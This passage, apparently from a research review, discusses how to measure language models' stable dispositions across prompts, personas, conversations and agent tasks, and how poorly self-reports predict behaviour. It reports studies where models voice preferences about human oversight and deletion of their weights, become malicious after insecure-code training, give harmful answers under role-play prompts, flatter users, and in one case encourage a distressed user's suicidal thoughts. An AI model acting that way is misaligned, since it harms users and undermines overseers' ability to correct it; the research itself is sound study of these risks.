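| 10 | 5 | 50 | .52 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | .52 |

Doubling the repetitions would barely improve the reliability, while doubling the formats would raise it from .35 to .52. Twenty formats with one answer each would do as well as ten formats with five answers each, with 20 answers instead of 50. Hung estimates that a reliability of .80 would take about 38 formats with five repetitions each.

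That projection assumes that new formats would differ from each other as much as the first five did. Two of those five, asking a model to choose and asking it to predict its choice, gave results that correlated at .99 once Hung averaged over the models. Adding more formats this similar would be little better than repeating an old one. The components are also imprecise because they were estimated from only five models.

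The number of formats a study needs depends heavily on the question. Hung also gives separate components for each outcome. Putting these into the formula with five repetitions, we find that three formats would be enough for a reliability of .80 on whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight, while preferences about repetitive work would take 24. For the deletion of a model's weights, the estimated variance between models was zero, so the formula gives no number of formats that would be enough.

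## What counts as the individual when the subject is a language model

Hung treated each model as an individual and each prompt format as one of its situations. Treating a person as an individual needs no defence, because a person has one body and one continuous memory. A language model, however, can hold thousands of conversations at once, each under different instructions, and often carries nothing over from one to the next. An investigator who averages over these conversations has to decide whose disposition the average describes.

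### Candidates for the individual

One candidate for the individual is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how likely it is to give each possible reply. Users rarely use the weights alone. The operator, the company or person that deploys the model, usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's first message. An agent also has a harness, the software that gives the model its tools. The same weights can run both a bank's helpdesk and a pirate character in a video game, so an investigator may prefer to treat the combination of weights, system prompt and harness as the individual.

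The individual could also be a persona, the character a model displays by default or because a prompt assigns it. Or it could be a single conversation, along with any notes the system has saved from earlier ones.

Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask which part of a language model, if any, could have a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the options. Chalmers (2025) rejected the weights, partly because the same model behaves so differently in different contexts. The hardware is no better a candidate, because servers in several cities may process successive messages of one conversation, and a single chip may process many conversations at once. Of the existing proposals, Beckmann and Butlin favour the model as it runs in one conversation, and they also find two views based on personas promising.

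An investigator can measure a language model's curtness without settling where a mind would be, but some facts that bear on that question also affect the measurement. For example, if a chat service sends the hard questions in a conversation to a different model, the transcript contains the behaviour of two sets of weights.

### What repeating a prompt can show

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines how strongly a model expresses a trait in a way that makes the problem clear. In slightly simplified notation,

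E(θ, c, x) = average trait score of the replies to question x, given weights θ and system prompt c

A model chooses its words partly at random, so its replies to the same prompt differ. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this sampling noise and gives a better estimate of E for one system prompt and one question. Suppose a model gives a flattering reply in 600 of 1,000 runs of the same prompt. The standard error is only about 1.5 percentage points, but the model might flatter in 5% of runs if the user asked about a poem instead of a business plan. The investigator has to vary the question, x, to detect such a difference, and vary the system prompt, c, to learn whether the tendency persists under other instructions.

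*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an early definition of a consistent trait that depends on the choice of prompts. The investigator chooses a set of prompts and a score, such as the percentage of truthful answers. A model has a consistent trait to the extent that its scores on samples of those prompts stay close to one value. By this definition, a model can be consistently truthful on one set of questions and erratic on another, so a claim about its truthfulness is incomplete unless the investigator names the set.

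### Questionnaires in 250 orders

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) examined how much a model's answers change when only the prompts change. Using their PERSIST framework, they gave personality questionnaires to 25 models whose weights anyone can download, and collected more than two million responses. The models rated 71 statements, such as "Tends to be disorganized", from 1 to 5. In most experiments they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the replies, to zero, so most of the variation they found is not sampling noise.

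Presenting the same statements in 250 different orders changed the ratings considerably. The ratings of larger models varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) had standard deviations above 0.3 for single statements. Some of the improvement with size may be superficial, because larger models gave more extreme ratings, which leaves less room for variation on a five-point scale.

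Question order affected the ratings because the researchers asked for them one at a time in a continuing conversation, where each model could see its earlier answers. Reordering made no difference when each statement had its own conversation. In a test with reworded statements, keeping the conversation history made ratings much more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, but less variable in the four larger models.

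Reasoning before answering usually made the ratings more variable. Tosato and colleagues suggest that models produce different justifications in different runs and then reach different answers. They ran this comparison at a temperature of 0.6, so it includes sampling noise, and a long chain of reasoning gives two runs more chances to diverge. Rewriting the questionnaires to suit language models left the variability about the same, so statements about human feelings were not its main cause.

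Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture for genuinely consistent behaviour. Their results don't establish this, because reliability also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose one model's ratings of a statement have a standard deviation of 0.3 across different orderings of the questionnaire. If the models' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, a single rating has a reliability of .36 / (.36 + .09), or .80. If the averages have a standard deviation of only 0.15, the reliability is .20, but averaging over 250 orderings would raise it to .98. The study does show that one run of a questionnaire is a poor measure of a model. It leaves open whether a model's ratings of itself match its behaviour.

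### A default character or a repertoire

Averaging over prompts is most useful if the model has a stable character to estimate. In 2022 and 2023, writers such as Shanahan and colleagues and the pseudonymous janus described language models as simulators that can play a wide range of characters, each a temporary product of role-play. If a model plays whichever character the context calls for, averaging over contexts is like averaging the temperaments of all the parts an actor has played.

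*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives more weight to training. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, which teaches it to simulate many kinds of character. They then post-train it to answer as a helpful assistant. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, say that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the chatbot behaves. They acknowledge that their view draws on the earlier accounts of role-play.

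Marks and colleagues draw part of their evidence from experiments in which training on a narrow task changed a model's behaviour generally. Models that learned to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly puts flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. The broad change did not occur when the prompts in the same training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, which fits this explanation because writing insecure code on request is no sign of malice.

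The account also helps an investigator decide which behaviours are evidence of the Assistant's dispositions. If a chatbot miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the model probably can't count them, so the error is poor evidence that the Assistant is careless or dishonest. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, because a model might also have goals that don't belong to the Assistant or to any other character.

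Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested how firmly training ties a model to its default character. They had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. The main dimension on which the roles differed, which they call the Assistant Axis, ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' default character was close to the reviewer and consultant end.

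The models had a recognisable default, but prompts could easily displace it. Without special instructions, they gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of a set of dangerous questions. When a prompt told them to play a character who would probably comply, the figure rose to between 65% and 89%. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) is consistent with this conclusion. It found that directions in the activations corresponding to four traits were already present very early in pre-training, and that post-training changed how strongly models expressed these traits without erasing the directions.

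Both positions can therefore be partly right. *R²A* (2026) separates the persona that a context selects from the way the model then behaves as that persona. For a model with several distinct personas, this gives

probability of an act = sum over personas of (probability that the context selects the persona × probability of the act for that persona)

Suppose a model has a frank persona that flatters users in 10% of replies and an eager one that does so in 80%. If the frank persona appears 98% of the time when users ask coding questions, the model flatters them in about 11% of those replies. If it appears only 70% of the time in emotional conversations, the rate there is 31%. A record with equal numbers of both kinds of conversation gives an average of 21%, which is accurate for that mixture but too high for coding questions and too low for emotional conversations. Someone who believes the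 model has a default character expects the mix of personas to be about the same in every context, while someone who believes it is role-playing expects the mix to vary with the context.

### When the prompt assigns the character

Researchers who use language models to simulate people want the prompt to determine the character. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, tested how well it does so, using symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They told seven models to be an adult with high, moderate or low symptoms, using three wordings for each level, or gave them no persona. In each of 3,473 separate conversations, the model described a typical workday and filled in a symptom questionnaire about itself. Three judge models, which did not see the instructions, then rated the description on the same scale, from 0 to 36. On a sample of 20 descriptions,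 the judges' average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

| Source of variance | Self-reports | Judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Remainder | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The same persona produced similar scores in separate conversations and in different models, as a simulation requires. But the table doesn't show that the models have nearly the same dispositions. The researchers chose personas that were far apart, with average self-reports of 1.2 for low symptoms, 18.5 for moderate and 29.0 for high, so the differences between personas were bound to be much larger than those between conversations or models. Similarly, if seven actors each played a miser and a spendthrift, nearly all the variance in their spending on stage would come from the difference between the two parts, even if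 the actors' own spending habits differed widely.

The conversations without a persona are better evidence about the models themselves. In those conversations, differences between models account for about 54% of the variance in self-reports and about 63% in the judges' ratings, as calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Much of the 54% comes from DeepSeek V3.2, whose self-reports averaged 7.9, while the averages for the other six models ranged from 12.4 to 17.9. All the conversations began with the same request, so these differences might not appear in other tasks.

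The 7% in the last row includes more than variation between repeated conversations. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes each language model shifts scores by the same amount under every persona. DeepSeek, however, had the lowest self-reports without a persona but the second-highest with the high-symptom persona. The statistical model has no term for such reversals, so they are counted in the 7%, although they may be as stable as an if-then profile. To compare models, an investigator should therefore analyse each persona separately or include a term for how differences between models vary by persona.

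### Whether a persona's effects carry over

Most personas combine many attributes, such as age, religion and attitude to risk. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the measured effect of one attribute holds elsewhere. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of small open models, each pair consisting of the same model before and after post-training. The models chose between two answers to each question. The researchers measured an attribute's effect as the change in the log odds of one answer (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other answer's).

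Suppose a model that plays a cautious person is equally likely to choose a risky or a safe investment. If changing "cautious" to "adventurous" raises the log odds of the risky choice by 1, its probability rises from 50% to 73%. If post-training doubles the effect, the log odds rise by 2 instead and the probability reaches 88%. Zhou and colleagues call this multiplier, here 2, a gain.

They estimated gains from 181 questions and used them to predict answers to 45 new ones. In six of the seven pairs, separate gains for each attribute and type of task predicted better than one overall gain, but the advantage was statistically clear only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. Even in OLMo-3 the improvement was modest, with the typical error falling from 1.05 to 1.01 in log odds.

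These gains were not much use for other models. Zhou and colleagues used the gains from each pair to predict the effects in every other pair, adjusting only the gains' overall size. In 40 of the 42 comparisons, the borrowed gains predicted worse than a single gain estimated from the target pair itself. A more flexible adjustment removed the clear losses but produced no clear benefit. When the researchers reworded the prompt, new estimates also beat the old gains in all six pairs tested. The old gains often remained useful when only the examples in the prompt or the country it mentioned changed.

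Adding other information to the persona had a much larger effect. In models before post-training, an attribute in a full profile of a person kept only 2–10% of the effect it had on its own. If "adventurous" kept 5% of its effect, it would raise the probability of the risky investment from 50% to about 51% instead of 73%. The longer prompt may explain some of this loss, and effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computation.

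Measuring how "religious" changes a model's answers therefore mainly shows its effect in that model, with similar wording and a similar profile. Larger models that answer freely may behave differently, since this study used small models that chose between two fixed answers. A persona whose answers are predictable can also misrepresent the people it describes. On one set of survey questions, the models got the direction of differences between human groups right only 57–70% of the time, whereas two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time.

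### Change within a conversation

Treating a persona as the individual assumes that it lasts through the conversation. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns and tracked the replies along the Assistant Axis. The models stayed close to their default character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, a model encouraged suicidal thoughts.

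Much of this movement, which the researchers call persona drift, seems to be a response to what the user has just written rather than a gradual loss of character. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the one before. If position depends mainly on the latest message, a user might restore the default character by changing the subject back to code. However, each message also reflects the conversation so far, so the effect of the latest message is hard to separate from gradual drift.

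Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found a slower change in a second experiment. The seven models talked for 18 turns with a partner that asked simple, neutral questions, and the researchers measured them after turns 6, 12 and 18. With the high-symptom persona, self-reports stayed at about 28, but the judges' ratings fell from 17.5 to 15.3 and then 14.0. The decline ranged from 1.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 5.5 for GPT 5.1.

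The judges rated the whole conversation up to each point, so the later turns may have changed more than these figures suggest. If each rating is the average of the turns it covers, the persona scored 17.5 in the first six turns, 13.1 in the next six and 11.4 in the last six. The ratings could also have fallen because the conversation moved to topics that gave the symptoms less chance to appear, or because the judges rated long transcripts differently. The steady self-reports are weak evidence that the persona lasted, because the model could still consult its instructions when it filled in the questionnaire.

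Ward and colleagues (2024) distinguished stationary traits, which stay consistent over an interaction, from reflective traits, which mirror the model's own earlier behaviour in that interaction. They found that truthfulness and harmfulness could each be stationary in some contexts and reflective in others. Reflective traits are another reason not to count turns as separate observations. Investigators can check for them by starting conversations in different ways, including with untruthful answers already in the conversation history.

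### Matching the individual to the question

The best choice of individual depends on what the investigator wants to predict.

| Question | Individual | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Does a company's chatbot flatter its customers? | The weights with the company's system prompt and harness | Requests, users and occasions |
| Is one model more flattering than another wherever people use it? | The weights | System prompts and harnesses as well |
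| Does a model that plays a patient stay in character? | The assigned persona in that model | Questions, wordings of the persona and lengths of conversation |
| Has a particular conversation gone wrong? | The conversation | Nothing, but examine turns from all parts of it |

Operators and customers mostly need an answer to the first question. The estimate doesn't have to hold for other companies' chatbots, but it may stop holding for this one if the company rewrites the system prompt or installs a new version of the model.

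Claims about the weights are the hardest to support, because the investigator has to decide which system prompts to include and how much each should count. A sample of the prompts that operators use would show how the model typically behaves. Differences between models found this way may not persist in real agent work.

Even a representative average can be the wrong figure for safety. *LLM Persona Unlearning* points out that a model may rarely express a trait by default but express it strongly when a prompt asks for it. If one system prompt in a thousand makes a model give harmful answers 90% of the time and the others never do, the average rate is 0.09%. An investigator worried about deliberate misuse should look for the system prompt that produces the highest rate, because an attacker would choose that one.

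## Whether models differ stably across tasks and can report it

A claim about a model's weights should hold across the tasks and harnesses in which people use the model. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for tendencies that hold in this way, using trajectories, the full records of agents' runs, including their messages, reasoning and actions. Their method, A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data), tests language models for stability and consistency in much the same way that Epstein and Mischel tested people.

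### Finding traits in agents' records

Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks and sorted them into 12 types of task, such as software engineering, customer dialogue, security and office work. They removed runs that were too short to analyse or involved several agents. To limit the influence of the largest benchmarks, they kept at most 30 trajectories from each combination of model, task type and harness. They then dropped any model that appeared in only one type of task, which left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models in 50 harnesses.

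They then calculated 318 features of each trajectory. LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns or expressions of certainty, produced 107 of them. The other 211 describe what the agent did. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled all 947,383 steps with categories such as planning, reasoning and executing. These 211 features record how often each category occurs, which categories occur together or follow one another, and when in the trajectory they appear.

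Some harnesses and tasks call for more planning than others, so the researchers fitted a mixed model to each feature:

feature value = overall mean + effect of the task type + effect of the harness + effect of the model + remainder

They then subtracted the task and harness effects. For example, if a harness raises the share of planning by 20 percentage points on average, they subtracted 20 points from the planning share of every trajectory in that harness. The equation needs a term for the model because one model may account for most of a harness's runs, and that model's habits would otherwise look like an effect of the harness.

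This adjustment removes only average effects. If a harness makes one model plan more and another plan less, the difference stays in the data. The equation also has no term for a model's lasting habits in one type of task, so it can't distinguish an if-then profile from chance variation.

Each feature then had to pass three filters.

| Filter | Requirement | Features remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task type | Split-half reliability of at least .70 | 179 |
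| Consistency across task types | Average correlation of at least .30 | 118 |
| Differences between models | ICC of at least .10 | 79 |

For the first filter, the researchers randomly split each model's trajectories on each task type. For the second, they correlated the models' averages on one task type with their averages on another, for every pair of task types that shared at least four models.

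An ICC of .10 sounds low, but it refers to a single trajectory. With 30 trajectories, the Spearman-Brown formula gives

reliability of the mean = (30 × .10) / (1 + 29 × .10) = 3 / 3.9 = .77

Zhao and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together across models. They found two factors in the features of agents' actions and four in the features of their language.

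| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex |
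| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus |
| Energetic | Narrates its work with phrases such as "let me check" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses words such as "no", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax M2.1 |

Some of these names are broader than what the features measure. A model with a high "responsible" score writes as if it were working alongside the reader, but it may still be careless with the reader's files.

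### What the filters do to the conclusion

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have traits that are stable across tasks and harnesses, but they kept only the features that were stable in this way. The Carleton students would also have looked more consistent if Mischel and Peake had dropped every measure that correlated poorly with the others.

Selecting features is reasonable when building a measure. Pure noise would rarely pass all three filters, so the study is good evidence that some features of agents' behaviour are stable, but not that their behaviour is stable in general, because three-quarters of the candidate features failed. Of the 179 features that were reproducible within a type of task, 61 did not carry over well enough to other types. Averaging those 61 over tasks would hide much of their stability within each type, as Mischel and Shoda warned.

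The researchers also selected the features and measured their stability on the same data. Features that passed partly by luck will have inflated coefficients, especially those just above a threshold. Selecting features on half of the models and measuring their stability on the other half would avoid this.

The features also overlap, so they provide less separate evidence than the number 79 suggests. For example, the list includes both articles and function words, but articles are function words. Six of the features in the planful factor are probabilities that a particular kind of step, including planning itself, is followed by planning. All six will be high for any model that plans nearly all the time.

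The cross-task threshold of .30 is low. Zhao and colleagues took it from Mischel's limit, which applies to single behaviours and not to averages like these. At a correlation of .30, a model in the top half on one type of task has only a 60% chance of being in the top half on another.

The two thresholds together imply a rough division of the variance. The first row of the table shows this division for a feature that only just passes, with an ICC of .10 and a cross-task correlation of .30, assuming each average covers 30 trajectories. The second row uses the median values for the 79 features, an ICC of .20 and a cross-task correlation of .49.

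| | General tendency | Lasting but specific to one task or measure | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature that only just passes | .10 | .21 | .69 |
| Typical surviving feature | .20 | .19 | .61 |
| Single observations at Carleton | .08 | .21 | .71 |

A feature can therefore pass the filters even if it depends on the situation about as much as the students' conscientiousness did. For such a feature, 30 trajectories give the reliability of .77 only if each comes from a different type of task. The reliability would be .69 if they were spread evenly over ten types, and only .30 if they all came from one.

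The typical surviving feature is more stable across tasks, with a general part about as large as its task-specific part. Even these figures are probably somewhat too high, because many models appear in only a few types of task, so some of their task-specific habits will count as general tendencies.

### Checking the scores

The published scores seem to include Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a release date in its name and once without, which allows an informal check of repeatability. Two random models typically differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on each factor. The two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 on five of the factors, but by 3.0 on the absolutist factor, where one is far above average and the other is below it. This is only one model, but it suggests that the five scores are moderately repeatable and that the absolutist score depends heavily on which runs are sampled.

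The two factors for actions also depend on annotations from a single model, GPT-OSS-120B. One person labelled 56 steps from eight trajectories for comparison, and agreement with the model was poor, at .30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning, the categories behind the two factors. The model found planning in 22 of the steps and the person in 11.

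Random labelling mistakes largely cancel over hundreds of thousands of steps, but a consistent bias would not. If the annotator treats a phrase such as "next, I will" as planning but misses plans in other forms, the planful score partly measures phrasing. Almost all of OpenAI's models have below-average planful scores. This could be a real difference, but some developers hide their models' reasoning, and an annotator can't label a plan that is missing from the record. The four language factors avoid annotator bias because LIWC-22 counts words.

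The trajectories that Zhao and colleagues describe as real-world behaviour come from benchmark runs, not from agents working for ordinary users. Just over half come from two collections of runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work through a command line. The traits may therefore be consistent partly because many of the tasks are alike.

The sample also makes it hard to compare older and newer models. Newer models score much lower on the responsible factor (a correlation of −.68 with release date). Zhao and colleagues suggest this may result from training for agent work, but older models may also have run on different benchmarks and in different harnesses, and the adjustment can't fully correct for this. Planfulness correlates with success at .38, and the researchers infer that it directly helps. But newer models are more planful and may succeed more often for other reasons.

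The researchers also repeated the analysis with each type of task removed in turn. The two action factors reappeared every time, with a similarity of at least .97, where 1 means identical. The language factors were less stable. Four appeared in only six of the twelve repetitions, and between three and six appeared in the others. The absolutist factor disappeared when the researchers removed dialogue tasks, and its similarity fell to .61 when they removed software engineering tasks.

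This test shows that the groups of features don't depend on any one type of task, at least for planfulness and deliberation. However, any two repetitions share most of their data, and similar groups of features don't guarantee that a model will keep its position relative to other models. A harder test would use each model's scores on eleven types of task to predict its behaviour on the twelfth. If the average correlation between types is .49, the prediction should correlate with the result at about .67 for models observed on all twelve types. The corresponding figure for the Carleton students' composite was .31. By this measure, language models are more consistent on the selected features than the students were on their measures, which were not chosen for consistency.

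### Self-reports and changes within one model

Labelling nearly a million steps is expensive, and giving a model a questionnaire would be easier. Two studies tested whether this would work by checking whether settings that change how a model describes itself also change how the same model behaves.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires about the Big Five and self-regulation, and had them do tasks adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, for example, they asked how many of 32 cards a model would turn over when some cards carried penalties. To measure sycophancy, they checked whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. They ran everything 27 times, with three repetitions for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

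Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, when chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy.

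These results provide little evidence about lasting differences between models. Suppose one model always rates itself as highly agreeable and always gives in to users, while another does neither. The questionnaire would distinguish them perfectly, but an analysis within either model would show no correlation, because neither the ratings nor the behaviour would vary. Han and colleagues also found that post-training makes self-reports much steadier, so they may have varied too little to predict behaviour.

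Some of the same researchers asked whether the questionnaires were too general. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the Big Five with questions about a specific act, based on the theory of planned behaviour. One question was whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in that particular game. They tested 11 models under about 54 conditions each. The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation in half of the tests, and in separate conversations with the same settings in the other half.

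The Big Five predicted almost nothing in either case. The table gives the results for the specific questions, which are about the model's attitude in the honesty task and its intention in the other three. The last column shows how well behaviour in one kind of session predicted behaviour in the other.

| Task | Self-report with behaviour, same conversation | Self-report with behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with itself, across conversations |
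|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The link for honesty mostly held when the conversation changed, but the link for sycophancy disappeared. The last column helps to explain why. The conditions that made a model more sycophantic in one kind of session did not do so in the other, so a questionnaire could not predict sycophancy in both. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour. A model that had just answered questions about a policy tended to follow it, so the correlation of .47 came from the conversation rather than from a disposition.

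The link for implicit bias remained but was reversed, so when a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, its answers were more stereotyped. Someone who knew about this reversal could still use the questionnaire to predict behaviour, but anyone who took the answers at face value would be misled. When the specific questions were pooled, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive link between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations.

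The stable failure rates that Pulipaka and colleagues found are consistent with the finding that the link for sycophancy disappeared. Models can differ reliably in how often they flatter users even if small changes in temperature or wording have no repeatable effect on any one model.

### Self-reports and differences between models

Testing whether a questionnaire could replace observation requires comparing models with each other. Zhao and colleagues did this by correlating their six factors with self-reported Big Five traits across models. The energetic factor correlated at .07 with extraversion, planfulness at .12 with conscientiousness, and the responsible factor at .20 with agreeableness, in the wrong direction. None was statistically significant.

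Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the questions to the behaviour much more closely in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They reworded statements from questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness to describe the advice a model gives. They then turned each statement into realistic dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't yet checked their savings or work schedule. They kept only dilemmas that three people agreed fitted the statement, which left 2,262. Each of 25 models answered every dilemma 20 times.

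To compare the models' recommendations with their self-reports, the researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that a model couldn't just follow an obvious norm. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the scale's midpoint needn't correspond to recommending the impulsive action in half of these dilemmas. More importantly, the models' order on the questionnaire often didn't predict their order in the dilemmas.

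*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether the problem lay in questionnaires written for people. Contreras wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times in fresh conversations. The answers formed five factors and were reproducible, with correlations of at least .965 between runs. This repetition largely removes the instability that Tosato and colleagues found in single runs of a questionnaire.

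Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary requests, and 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the same five traits. The table shows how the models' self-reports correlated with these ratings.

| Trait | Observed correlation | Reliability of people's ratings | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .62 | −.18 |
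| Boldness | .10 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .31 | .71 |

The average observed correlation was .09. Guardedness is especially informative because people rated it most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

Only verbosity showed much agreement, and the evidence for it is weak. Its observed correlation has a 95% interval from −.18 to .70, and the corrected correlation is high partly because the ratings were so unreliable. Self-reported verbosity also correlated at only .12 with the number of words the models wrote.

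Self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with ratings by judge models and .18 with ratings by people, so the questionnaire would have looked much better in a study that used only judge models.

### Whether better sampling would close the gap

Epstein attributed weak correlations to observing behaviour too few times. This may partly explain Contreras's results, because people rated only about 12 replies per model. Contreras's correction for unreliability may also be too small. He estimated reliability by splitting each model's ratings at random, so different people's ratings of the same reply could fall into both halves. The halves then agree partly because they share replies, so the estimate overstates how well the ratings would hold for new replies. However, a larger correction wouldn't make the negative correlations for deference and guardedness positive.

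A-B-D is a better test of Epstein's explanation because it has about 350 trajectories per model on average. Suppose the energetic factor and extraversion really correlate at .50 and noise alone reduces the observed correlation to .07. By Spearman's formula, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities would have to be .14. If the questionnaire had a reliability of .80, the energetic score would need a reliability of about .02, which isn't plausible for a factor built from features that passed the three filters. If both reliabilities were .80, correcting for noise would raise the correlation only from .07 to .09.

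Taubenfeld and colleagues also had plenty of data, with hundreds of dilemmas for each trait on average. Collecting 20 answers to each dilemma added little, because a model typically gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time, even on dilemmas that divided people evenly. But estimating a general tendency mostly requires many different situations, so too little data is a poor explanation for the gap as a whole.

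A loose match between the questions and the behaviour is a better explanation for the result in A-B-D. Extraverted people seek company, while an "energetic" agent writes "let me check" as it works at a command line, so there is no strong reason to expect a model's self-reported extraversion to predict how energetic it is, even if the self-report is accurate. Comparing planfulness with conscientiousness is fairer, but conscientiousness also includes carrying out the plan.

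Closer matching doesn't remove the gap, however. Contreras had people rate the same traits that the questionnaire covered, and Taubenfeld and colleagues built their dilemmas from the statements themselves. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) went further and kept only tasks on which people's behaviour correlated significantly with their self-reports. They designed the tasks for narrow parts of the Big Five, such as trust or curiosity, and revised them until they met this standard. For the final 11 tasks, these correlations ranged from .21 to .54.

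Yang and colleagues measured the gap as the average squared difference between self-report and behaviour on a five-point scale. It was .445 for people, or a typical difference of about 0.7 points. Among Qwen3 models the gap rose with size, from .234 at 8 billion parameters to 1.541, or about 1.2 points, at 235 billion. But a small gap isn't always a good sign. The smallest Qwen model had a gap of .189 mainly because both its self-reports and its behaviour stayed near the middle of the scale.

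This measure can't show whether a questionnaire ranks models correctly. If every model rated its own anxiety one point lower than its behaviour suggested, the gap would be large but the ranking would be perfect. The comparison with people also somewhat favours people, because Yang and colleagues chose the tasks because they agreed with human self-reports.

The small number of models is a more serious limitation. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant, so Contreras could easily have missed a moderate relationship for any one trait. The p-values in A-B-D imply that about 65 models answered the questionnaire, which gives the correlation of .07 a 95% interval from roughly −.18 to .31. The upper end is close to the .30 that Zhao and colleagues cite for people. Models from the same company also resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is probably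 greater.

Averaging over traits gives a firmer result, with an interval of −.07 to .18 for Contreras's average correlation. A questionnaire might therefore work for one or two traits, but these results are evidence against even moderate agreement across all five.

Treating a questionnaire as one more situation makes the gap easier to understand. Contreras's models answered the same items almost identically every time, but this shows stability over time only within that situation. He also wrote items, intended to measure the same traits, that described a scenario and offered four responses. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the ordinary ones, with an average correlation of −.07. If the ranking depends this much on the kind of question, there is little reason to expect either kind to predict how a model will handle a customer or a programming task.

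Direct observation may need far fewer than a million steps. For a feature with the typical components in A-B-D (.20, .19 and .61), two runs from each of ten types of task would give a reliability of about .80. An investigator could therefore compare a few models on such a feature by collecting 20 runs of each, provided the types of task resemble the work the models will do.

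## Whether users' dispositions can be recovered from their conversations

An investigator can rerun a model to get more observations but can't rerun a user, so estimates of users' dispositions have to come from what they have already written. The amount of writing needed depends on how much a single post or conversation reveals about its writer.

### Three posts each from 1,667 people

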